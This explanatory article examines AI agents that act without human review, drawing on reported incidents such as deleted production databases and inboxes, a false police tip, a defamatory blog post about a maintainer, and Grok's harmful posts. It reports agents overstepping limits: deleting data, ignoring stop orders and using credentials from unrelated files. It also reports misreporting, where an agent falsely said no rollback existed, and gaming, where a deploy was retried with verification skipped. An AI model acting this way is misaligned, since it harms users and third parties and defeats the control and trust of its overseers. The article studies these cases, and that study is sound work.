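# Why AI assistants that act without human review are a safety concern

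## What does it mean for an assistant to act unattended?

An AI assistant acts unattended when its action takes effect before any person has reviewed it. AI assistants are products built on language models, which are programs that generate text. Early assistants only answered users. ChatGPT, Claude and their competitors now also act for users by sending messages, deleting files, running commands on a computer and spending money, often without anyone checking first.

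Many unattended actions are harmless and wanted. Someone who has an assistant send meeting reminders does not want to read each one first, because the purpose is to save that work. "Unattended" therefore refers to the lack of review, whether or not the user gave permission. Overreach is action beyond what the user asked for or would have allowed, and it can happen even when the user is asked to approve an action, if they click "yes" without reading.

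### From a sentence to an effect

Suppose a customer complains to a small shop about a late parcel, and the owner tells an assistant to deal with it. The assistant writes, "We will refund the full price by Friday." So far this is only text on the owner's screen, and if the owner closes the window, the customer never receives the promise.

To send its sentence to the customer, the model needs a tool, which is a function that other software provides, such as searching the web or sending an email. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, writes in a glossary that without tools the model "can only respond with text". With an email tool, the model can put its sentence in a tool call, a short block of structured text that software executes. The tool call contains the name of the tool and the values to fill in, here the customer's address and the body of the message.

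The model has not yet sent anything. According to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". The block goes to the harness, the software that runs the model's tool calls and decides which ones need approval. (In Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent*, the harness also manages the model's context, prompts and state.) The harness checks the request to send an email against its settings. If the settings allow the call, ordinary code passes the address and text to a mail service. Seconds later the customer reads that the money will arrive by Friday, and cannot tell that the owner has never seen the promise.

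OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same sequence for the company's GPT models, and its sample code includes a function for sending email. The sample function prints the address and message for the developer and returns the status "sent" without sending anything. A developer could replace it with a function that sends real email, and the model's output would not need to change. Whether the model's message is a test or a promise to a customer depends on code that the model does not receive.

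The sequence usually repeats. The result of each call goes back to the model, which may respond with another call, until it produces a reply with no call in it or something stops the run. An assistant that carries out a task over many such steps is an agent. *Designing agentic loops* (Willison, 2025), a programmer's essay on how to use these systems, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". If the shop owner has forty complaints and types "deal with the complaints", that one instruction can produce forty emails.

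### Where a person can stand

The refund email can be a draft, a message awaiting approval or a message already sent. The wording is the same in all three cases, but they differ in whether and where the process stops for a person.

When a model only drafts an email, the draft stays in the owner's mail program until the owner sends it. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, Google's Gemini replied that it could not send messages directly but could help draft them.

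A harness that holds a finished message for approval has paused at a confirmation step, a point where the system must wait for a person to approve an action before taking it. A confirmation step that covers a single tool call is a permission prompt. The TechRadar reviewer got one in ChatGPT, opened the details to read the exact email, and clicked Allow. That was the last point at which a person could have changed the outcome, and the email arrived in a work inbox seconds later.

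If the assistant has already sent the message, the owner may learn of it from an activity log, or the following week when the customer writes to ask where the money is.

Which of these happens depends largely on configuration. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes settings in Claude's apps that let the user choose, for each kind of action, whether to always allow it, require approval or block it. A user can let Claude read a calendar but require approval for every invitation it sends. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the system is, so even a very capable agent may have to consult its user before each step. It sorts agents into five levels by the user's role. At the lowest level of autonomy, the user is an operator who does most of the planning. At the next three, the user is a collaborator, a consultant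 and then an approver. At the highest, the user is an observer who can watch a log and press an emergency off switch but cannot otherwise intervene.

The "approver" level is less safe than its name suggests, because the agent consults the user only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. Anything it fails to classify as consequential goes ahead unattended, and the essay lists this classification among the problems developers have yet to solve.

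There are real reasons to remove human review. Willison writes that approving almost every command is tedious, and that the interruptions make coding agents much less effective at solving problems by trial and error. He calls the setting that approves everything "YOLO mode", and describes it as both very dangerous and key to the most productive results. Product defaults have also moved toward less human review. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's glossary, interactive terminal sessions in current versions start in a mode where a second model reviews actions instead of the user, and most actions run without a permission prompt. That review may catch many problems, but the actions are still unattended in the sense used here, because no person has looked at them.

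For a rough idea of scale, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls that customers' software had made through the company's programming interface. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of them. About 8,000 calls, or 0.8 percent, appeared irreversible, meaning that their effects would be impossible to undo, or much harder to undo than the action was to take. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer.

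Neither number should be given much weight. A person involved "in some way" may not have read the specific call, and Anthropic cannot see reviews that happen later inside a customer's own system. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit the same files repeatedly. The irreversible share is probably higher for an assistant that works mainly in someone's mailbox.

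### A wrong answer and a wrong action

When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, a person reads it before it has any consequences. The reader may believe it, but can also doubt it, look it up or do nothing. When an assistant acts unattended, no one makes this last check before the action takes effect.

The customer reads the refund email but can't catch the mistake, because the email looks like a promise from the shop. Only the owner, who was not consulted, knows that the shop never meant to make that promise.

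*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the hypothetical example of a user outside Japan who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. If a chatbot had only suggested the flight, the user would have been briefly puzzled and ignored it, without anyone having to design a safeguard. When the agent can make the purchase itself, something else has to stop it. The white paper considers several options: a more reliable model, a product that requires approval, a user who never gives the agent the power to buy, and an airline that insists on human consent.

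A person who reads each answer can catch an error before asking the next question, but when an agent works unattended, a mistake at one step becomes input to the next. Shavit and colleagues warn that rare errors compound over long sequences. If each step goes right 99 times in 100 and errors are independent, a fifty-step task has only about a 60 percent chance of containing no error. Their white paper also recommends that actions people can review only afterwards be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. An email to a customer is hard to reverse, because the owner can apologise for a mistaken promise but cannot take back the email once the customer has read it.

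Gamers use "Leeroy Jenkins" as a nickname for acting before the group has agreed. It comes from a 2005 video of the online game World of Warcraft, in which a group is still discussing its battle plan when a player of that name, who has been away from the keyboard, charges in shouting it and gets everyone killed. The nickname is informal and doesn't specify why someone acted early.

### Specification gaming and the boat race

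One well-known explanation for bad behaviour by AI systems is specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal terms of a goal without achieving what its author intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) compares it to a student who copies homework to get good marks.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a classic example, a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program improves by trial and error at whatever earns it a higher score, called the reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress towards the finish, but the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. Instead, the program found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they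 reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

The boat program played a video game ten years ago, wrote no messages and harmed nobody, but researchers still study the same problem in language models. They usually call it reward hacking, which means that a model exploits flaws in the score developers use to train it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, for instance, describes fine-tuning models on 13 types of exploit to find out whether they would then use other types.

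The boat example shows a gap between a score and a purpose, and it applies to an assistant only where there is such a gap. It does not show an assistant acting when it should have asked, because nobody in the game had a plan to agree on or a right to be consulted.

### Four causes of a bad unattended action

If the shop owner is unhappy that "We will refund the full price by Friday" is now in the customer's inbox, the simplest explanation is that the assistant made a mistake. The owner was content for refunds to go out when the shop owed them, but the assistant mixed up two orders, and this customer's parcel had arrived on time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* has a similar category, "honest mistakes", for an agent that misjudges how far an action will reach, for instance by treating a shared resource as a test copy.

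An assistant can overreach even when its facts are right. The parcel was late and the amount is correct, but the owner had asked for an apology and the assistant committed the shop's money. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour and gives examples adapted from an internal log. One agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials instead of asking for permission. Another, asked to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project), issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. Training can make such cases more likely by tilting a model towards acting rather than asking.

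Error and overreach are hard to separate, even in Anthropic's own account, which attributes one deletion of remote branches to both "a misinterpreted instruction" and overeagerness. In another example, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. The agent was guessing which job the user meant and could easily have been wrong, and acting on that guess without asking went beyond what the user had authorised. One way to separate the two is to count an action as overreach if the user would still have objected had the assistant got every fact right.

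Specification gaming also requires a stated goal or score that the bad action satisfies. If the shop's software rates the assistant on the number of complaints it closes, promising everyone a refund would raise its score. Without such a target, the boat race does not explain the email. Likewise, an assistant that deletes its user's inbox is gaming the instruction only if the instruction literally called for an empty inbox. Anthropic's list of reasons for dangerous actions does not include specification gaming. Besides attacks from outside, its remaining category is a misaligned model that pursues its own goal, which the company reported not currently seeing in practice. Still, one example from the log could count as gaming. A command to deploy software failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips verification. If the task was to get the software deployed,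 the second attempt followed the instruction but defeated the purpose of the check. It also clearly exceeded what the user had authorised, so a single action can have two causes.

The last possibility is that the customer's complaint contained a hidden instruction to promise a refund. This is prompt injection, a security problem in which an attacker plants hostile instructions in material that the model reads. Willison treats it as a separate safety problem from agents that do damage by accident, and worries about it more. Error, overreach and specification gaming can happen without an attacker whenever an assistant has a tool and nobody checks the call.

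## What happens when model output is posted or sent unchecked?

On the night of 18 July 2026, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running the model in its own automated test, not at a customer's request. Customers can use the same model, which *Prompting best practices* in the Claude Platform Docs lists among the current ones.

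According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model's task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". It had to open a page, think of something a visitor might do there, and do it. Anthropic's instructions ruled out logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and sending anything destructive, but not using forms. One of the pages was on a police website about unsolved murders and had a form for tips.

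The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case." It added that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. According to Anthropic's report, as covered in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the page contained no description of a perpetrator. The model also left the name and contact fields empty, so a detective who took the tip seriously would have had nobody to call back.

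The police said that the website's records had the tip marked as spam and that it never reached homicide investigators. They did not explain why it was marked as spam. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October by the department's account, or 8 October by its own. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until then and had to search their records to find it.

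The department called the delay "unacceptable". It found no sign that anyone had breached its systems, but it objected to an AI system presenting something it had made up "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide". It reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

Anthropic's October report also covers other unintended actions on real websites. The company attributes most of the incidents to Claude working around a restriction when it cannot finish a task. That doesn't explain the tip, because no restriction was blocking the model. Anthropic says Claude appears to have "only been producing example content for the task" and was not trying to mislead anyone. This is plausible, because the model had to imagine a visitor to the page, and a visitor to a page with a tip form might well have a tip. The same words would have been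 harmless test data on a copy of the website that wasn't connected to a police department. But this account is the developer's own interpretation of its model's behaviour, and Anthropic says its view may change with further analysis.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that the cases the company has found so far had "minimal real-world impact". That seems right for the tip, but only because a filter on the receiving end happened to stop the message, not because of anything the model or Anthropic did. Nobody has said whether the filter would stop the next one. If the tip had gone through, investigators might have spent hours on it, or a family might have heard that a witness had come forward. Anthropic could not have recalled the tip. It could only have told the police to ignore it, after finding out that it existed.

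### The maintainer who rejected an agent's code

The Philadelphia tip did not name a suspect, but in February 2026 an agent published an attack on a real person and identified him by name.

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. As a maintainer, he helps decide which changes go into the project's code. An agent with an account named MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make part of the library faster. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets people run agents on their own computers. Shambaugh closed the proposal. Matplotlib's policy required a human who understood the code to stand behind each contribution, and the maintainers had set this job aside for newcomers who wanted to learn.

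The agent responded with a blog post accusing Shambaugh by name of gatekeeping and prejudice. It used his past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, and speculated that he felt threatened and was protecting his territory. By Shambaugh's account, it also searched the internet for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. It then linked to the post in the public discussion of the rejected code, where his colleagues would see it.

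The person who set up the agent later contacted Shambaugh anonymously. The operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, and said they had neither told the agent to write the attack nor read it before it was posted. They usually supervised the agent with replies a few words long. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator often told it to respond by itself and not to ask.

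No one can check most of this. A person could have ordered the attack and blamed the agent afterwards. Shambaugh considered that possibility but thought it more likely that the agent had acted without direction. If the operator was telling the truth, no person read the article before it was published.

Shambaugh noticed the article himself because the link was in his own project's discussion. The agent soon published an apology, but it wouldn't reach everyone who had read the article. People were already arguing about the dispute on other sites, and some took the agent's side. Shambaugh also worried that an employer might one day ask an AI system to look into him as a job applicant, and that the system might find the article and repeat its accusations without the context.

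The technology news site Ars Technica then covered the affair in an article containing quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The reporter had used the tool as an aid and failed to check its output, so this was a case of human carelessness, not of an agent acting alone. The site retracted the article and apologised. Shambaugh still had a second set of false statements under his name within days, this time from a publication that readers had more reason to trust.

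He had not agreed to take part in anyone's experiment. When a coding agent deletes the wrong files, they usually belong to the person who chose to use the agent and could have weighed the risk against the time it saves. When an agent publishes something about a stranger, it can harm the stranger for the operator's benefit. The stranger also can't turn the agent off or change its settings, and in this case he couldn't find out whose it was.

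### A thank-you email and three hundred others

Even a true and friendly message can be unwelcome. On Christmas Day 2025, Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language and the UTF-8 text encoding, received an email signed by Claude Opus 4.5 that warmly thanked him for his contributions to computing.

The sender was part of AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage. Sage gives several AI models a shared goal and their own computers and email accounts, and lets anyone watch online. That day's goal was to perform random acts of kindness. The programmer Simon Willison used the project's public logs to work out what had happened. The agent had decided to thank people whose work it considered important. It found Pike's address, which he had not published to invite email, in the technical record of a code change on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work.

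Pike was furious and posted the email with an obscene reply, condemning the AI industry for harming the planet and society and then having its machines thank him for his devotion to simpler software. The organisers then instructed their agents not to send unsolicited email. The instruction came too late to stop the email to Pike, but it will prevent others if the agents follow it.

One unwanted email is a small harm, but Pike's was not the only one. AI Village's organisers had reported that, while pursuing an earlier goal, their Claude agents sent about 300 emails in two weeks to charities and games journalists. Most contained factual errors or made-up information, and many never arrived because the agents had invented the addresses.

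Someone who writes 300 individual emails has to make some choice about who is worth writing to, because each one takes work. An agent can write all 300 from one instruction, with little effort from the person who gave it, but the recipients still need as much time to deal with them. If each recipient spends one minute working out whether the email deserves an answer, they lose five hours between them, while the operator may have spent less than a minute on the whole batch.

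Spam has worked this way for decades, but ordinary spam is easy to recognize because the sender has written one message for everybody. A model can mention each recipient's actual work, and people have long taken that kind of detail as a sign that someone made an effort for them.

### Grok's replies on X

Shambaugh and Pike each dealt with one agent. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to any user of the social network X who tags its account in a conversation. No employee reads the replies before they appear, and there are too many for employees to check.

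On 8 July 2025 the account began posting antisemitic messages. It praised Adolf Hitler, suggested that people with Jewish-sounding surnames were prone to a certain kind of hatred, and called itself "MechaHitler". At users' request, it also wrote graphic descriptions of the rape of Will Stancil, a Minneapolis lawyer and policy researcher, and gave advice on breaking into his home. Users noticed before xAI acted. The company then deleted posts and temporarily stopped the account from replying in text.

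Several days later the company apologised and explained the cause. It had changed the instructions that the software gave the model with each conversation, telling Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post it was answering. According to xAI, the change was live for 16 hours and led the model to echo extremist posts.

A change to Grok's instructions affected every conversation in which someone tagged it, whereas one employee's offensive reply doesn't change what other employees write. Users could also see the offensive replies, and those who enjoyed them asked for more. Within hours, a fault that might have produced one bad answer in a private chat became a public event.

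xAI was in an unusually good position to clean up. By then it owned X as well as Grok, so it could delete the posts without asking anybody. A company whose agent had emailed the same text to strangers could have deleted nothing. Even so, users had taken screenshots, news organisations had quoted the posts, and Stancil had already read what the account had written about him.

The second episode began around the end of 2025, when X users found that they could reply to a photograph of a woman, ask Grok to show her in a bikini or less, and have the altered picture appear in the same thread, where she and her followers could see it. Some did this with pictures of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 190 a minute, and that some 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

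The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and did not examine users' requests, so its figure cannot show how many of the images were real people's photographs altered without their consent. The true number of victims could be far below three million and still be very large. X first restricted the feature to paying subscribers, then said in mid-January that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. By then, regulators in several countries had opened investigations.

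The user knew exactly what they were asking Grok for and got it, so this was not overreach. In the cases of Anthropic's tip and the email to Pike, by contrast, nobody wanted the particular message that went out. Here, the woman in the photograph would have objected, but no part of the process gave her a chance to. Asking the user to confirm the post would not have helped her, because the user would have said yes.

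### Apple's headlines and Otter's transcripts

Companies had the same problem before agents were common. In late 2024, Apple introduced a feature on its newer iPhones that condensed several notifications into a line or two. In December, it combined several BBC News notifications into a summary that falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. An earlier summary of New York Times notifications stated that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had been arrested, when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for his arrest.

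Apple's feature generated the false summary, but readers saw it beside the BBC's name and logo. The BBC learned of the error from people's screenshots and complained, but it could do little else. Each phone generated its own summary, so the BBC could not see which readers had received a false one or send them a correction. After further errors, Apple switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025.

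Accurate text can do as much damage if it goes to the wrong person. Otter, a service that records and transcribes meetings, could automatically email the transcript to attendees. In 2024 the engineer Alex Bilzerian had a video call with a venture capital firm that was considering a deal with him. After he left, the investors kept talking while Otter was still transcribing. It then emailed him the whole transcript, including hours of confidential discussion of the firm's business. According to the Washington Post, the investors apologised profusely, but Bilzerian called off the deal.

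Otter responded that users control their sharing settings and can change them. Otter had followed its settings, and the investors could have changed them. But a person asked to forward the transcript would very likely have looked at what was in it, or at least remembered that the conversation had continued after the guest left. The email went out automatically, so nobody had that chance to stop it. Apple could correct a false headline with a true one, but the investors had nothing to correct, because Bilzerian had read what they actually said.

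Restoring a deleted file from a backup may fix the mistake completely. Some mail programs let users cancel an email for a few seconds after pressing "send", and a website's owner can delete a post, but neither undoes the effect on people who have already read the message. The time between posting and discovery therefore matters a great deal. It was hours for Grok in July 2025 and ten weeks for the Philadelphia tip, but the tip did less harm, mainly because no one had read it.

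Nobody knows how many such messages there are. The well-known cases are likely to be the ones in which the victim was able to complain publicly. Shambaugh and Pike are programmers with an audience, who recognised that they were dealing with an agent and could explain this to others. Grok posts in public. But a charity worker who gets a friendly email full of errors may just delete it, and the Philadelphia police did not know that they had anything to report.

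### Is the person who let it post to blame?

Some people think the emphasis should be on the people who deploy these systems, since somebody chose to give the agent an email account and to connect Grok to X. Companies have long sent automatic letters without review, including to customers who have died, and no one blames the mailing software. On this view, the operators wrote to Pike and attacked Shambaugh using a complicated tool, and saying that "the agent" did it only helps them avoid blame.

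Much of this is right. Anthropic chose the Philadelphia model's task and gave it live websites to work on. The MJ Rathbun operator chose to tell an agent not to ask. An agent cannot pay damages or feel ashamed, and its apology to Shambaugh had no consequences for it. If operators expected to be held responsible for every message as if they had typed it, more of them would probably read the messages first.

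The person behind an agent can be hard to identify. Anybody could have created the account Shambaugh was dealing with, and the computer it ran on could have been anywhere. He learned something about the operator only because the operator chose to write to him, and even then he did not learn a name. The operator had also used models from several companies, so no one company could see everything the agent was doing.

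In other cases, more than one party is to blame. Musk wrote in January 2026 that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. That is fair to the users who typed the requests, but it does not address the responsibility of the company that built the tool, connected it to a social network and had its own account publish the results. The pictures would not have appeared without the choices of both the users and the company, so blaming one is no reason to excuse the other.

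Blame also depends on someone finding out what happened. Anthropic accepted that its model had sent the tip and reported this publicly, which is about as much as one can ask of an operator after the fact. But it was better able to monitor its models than almost any other operator, and it still took 72 days. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight organisation Transluce welcomed the disclosure but argued, in a statement that Bot Mutiny quotes from TechCrunch, that it showed the need for independent verification. The police had depended on the sender to tell them that the tip was false.

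Because the operator is responsible for what an agent posts or sends, the operator has reason to take more care before anything goes out. For a message to strangers, the easiest precaution is often to have the agent write a draft and a person send it. Sage's agents could have left the email to Pike as a draft for one of the organisers, who might have considered whether Pike would want it.

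## What happens when an assistant deletes or changes data unasked?

A backup can often reverse a deletion, but people may not know at the time whether a usable one exists. In some of the best-known cases, the user had explicitly told the agent not to act.

### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app for its members. He was using Replit, a platform where an agent writes and runs software from descriptions in ordinary language. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the production database, which held the real data. According to SaaStr, the database contained 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles.

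Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, and had told the agent not to proceed without his approval. By SaaStr's count, he gave eleven warnings in capital letters. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, because Replit had no way to enforce one. The agent could still edit code and run database commands. It could also reach the live data, because Replit used a single database for testing and for the finished app, something Lemkin had never imagined.

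After some of its database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that destroyed the data. Lemkin apparently had no chance to interrupt. The agent later wrote, "I destroyed months of work in seconds," according to Fortune.

When Lemkin asked about getting the data back, the agent falsely told him that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, would not work, and that it had "destroyed all database versions". The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that also reverses database changes, and Lemkin did recover the data. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation, so it was probably guessing about the product it was part of.

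The false answer could have been worse than the deletion. Someone who believes no backup exists may stop looking for one, and SaaStr wrote that the agent's statement nearly prevented the recovery. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* (2025) lists reports that the agent also made up test results and some 4,000 users.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones.

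### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, the software behind the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh. It had sorted a small "toy" inbox for weeks without trouble, so she gave it access to her real one. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to."

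The agent began deleting emails while Yue followed from her phone. Willison (2026) reproduced her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 pm she asked what was going on. She told it not to do that at 6:01 and to stop at 6:02, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". Meanwhile, the agent issued a command to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" except a list of emails to keep, and another to keep looping until the old mail was gone. Yue ran "like I was defusing a bomb" to the Mac mini running the agent and shut down its processes.

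Çıtak (2026) reports in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* that Yue lost more than 200 emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only that the agent tried to delete them. The commands in the screenshot moved emails to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so Yue could probably have restored them.

Yue blamed context compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session gets close to the limit, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and by her account the summary left out the instruction to wait. The model would then have been working from text that described a clean-up but didn't ask it to get approval.

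Compaction may well be the cause, but that is a user's diagnosis, and Yue was not sure of it herself. In replies collected in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had earlier removed every "be proactive" line she could find in the agent's settings, but might have missed one. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent continued after she told it to stop, since those messages were new. A screenshot can't show whether the messages were waiting in a queue until the current run of commands finished, or whether the model received them and carried on regardless.

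*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study of OpenClaw agents, describes how the software prompts the agent to save important information just before compaction and reloads a set of instruction files on every turn. If Yue had put her request in one of those files instead of in the chat, compaction would not have removed it, though the model could still have failed to follow it.

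### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a popular coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it. The next day the company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

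The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the company's system, when it ran into login details that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

The agent needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for software, to delete the volume. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it gave access to everything in his Railway account. The agent used the token in a single request to Railway's API, which lets other programs send Railway commands. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume, which turned out to hold the production data. Crane said this took nine seconds.

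No one could have stepped in during those nine seconds. Within ten minutes Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive, who replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

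The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable on Crane's screen, but the data was recovered. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway announced the recovery in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and explained that the company keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about why a token for managing web addresses could erase a company's records. Crane wrote that every Railway token effectively had full access. According to Abdelwahab, narrower kinds existed, but the page for creating tokens did not make the choice clear, and the easiest route produced a token with more access than the job required.

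Abdelwahab also disclosed that a volume deleted through Railway's website could be recovered for 48 hours, while a deletion through the API was immediate and could not be undone. Railway had designed the website for people who might click the wrong thing and the API for scripts that engineers had written and tested beforehand. The agent's request did not come from a person clicking or from a tested script.

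### GPT-5.6 Sol and the home folder

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, a model aimed at programmers, on 9 July 2026. The next day the technology investor Matt Shumer wrote that it had deleted "almost ALL" of the files on his Mac.

Shumer was running the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on a clean-up task. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026), the main agent started a sub-agent to handle part of the work, and the sub-agent issued a command to delete Shumer's entire home folder. He stopped it after it had deleted much of the folder's contents. The command, "rm -rf", deletes a folder and everything inside it without asking for confirmation or moving anything to the Mac's Trash.

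Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explained the usual cause of such deletions in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Computers store the location of a user's personal folder under the name HOME, where programs can look it up. The model would try to point HOME to a temporary folder, then delete the real personal folder by mistake. For example, if the change applies in only part of a script, a command meant to clear the temporary folder can clear the user's documents instead.

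Shumer acknowledged that he had turned on full-access mode. Codex can run in a sandbox that confines it to certain folders unless someone approves an exception. Full access removes that limit. Sottiaux added that most of the deletions occurred with "auto review" off as well. OpenAI describes auto review as a separate model call that decides whether a risky action should run, and lists deleting data among the actions it is meant to block.

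*OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) reports two more complaints. Joey Kudish, a developer, said the model finished his task correctly and then began a clean-up he hadn't requested. It passed a wrong or incomplete path to a sub-agent, which started deleting files from his home folder. Kudish restored them from backups. Bruno Lemos, a developer in Brazil, said the model had wiped a live production database. In his screenshot, the model wrote that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". Such tests can clear a database on purpose, which is harmless on a test copy.

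Some of these failures were mistakes in doing what the user wanted, while others also involved actions the user had not authorized. Shumer's case was mainly a mistake. He wanted a clean-up, and would have had no complaint if HOME had referred to a temporary folder. Lemos's case looks similar, since the tests would have been fine somewhere else. Kudish had not asked for a clean-up, so the model overstepped by starting one and then got the path wrong. The PocketOS agent may have been mistaken about what the volume contained, but it also overstepped. Crane could reasonably have objected to its taking a token from an unrelated file even if the volume had been empty.

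The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI said the deletions were extremely rare and should not happen even with full access. The company had warned before release that the model could go beyond what users asked.

People who turn the protections off often have an ordinary reason. On OpenAI's user forum, in the thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one person who had used Codex before GPT-5.6 existed reported losing about 240 gigabytes. That user had turned on full access because Codex could not create files inside its sandbox without a workaround. Another user had told Codex to delete unnecessary files in one project folder and watched it start deleting files across the whole drive. They lost 700 gigabytes, possibly including college work, and were waiting for an external disk to attempt a recovery when they posted.

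The problem extends beyond OpenAI's models and beyond last summer's. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes an incident in August 2026. By early November, a user of the newer GPT-6 Sol had filed a complaint titled *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*. This is one person's report, so it shows only that complaints have continued.

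### Amazon's disputed case

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI tool had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make certain changes in mid-December 2025. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, which led to a 13-hour interruption of a system used by customers. According to the article, Amazon blamed the incident on "user error, not AI error".

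Amazon replied the next day that the cause was user error, not AI. It said someone had misconfigured a role, the set of permissions attached to an account, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. It described the event as extremely limited, affecting only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. It also said no customer had contacted it about the event.

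Amazon also told reporters that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting, but that the employee involved had broader permissions than expected. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* adds that Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people, and that the agent had its operator's permissions.

Most of this is compatible with the Financial Times account. A misconfigured role explains why Kiro was able to delete the environment but not why it chose to, and Amazon's statement did not deny that Kiro made that choice. However, the published accounts do not include the engineers' instruction. If they had asked for something that made a rebuild reasonable, Kiro did not overreach and Amazon's description of the incident as "user error" is fair. If they had asked for a small repair, that description leaves out Kiro's overreach.

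The newspaper and Amazon also disagree about a second incident. The newspaper reported at least two outages, but Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected its cloud business was entirely false. Gizmodo relayed that the other incident had not affected any "customer-facing AWS service", so they may partly disagree about what counts as an outage.

### Twenty researchers and some OpenClaw agents

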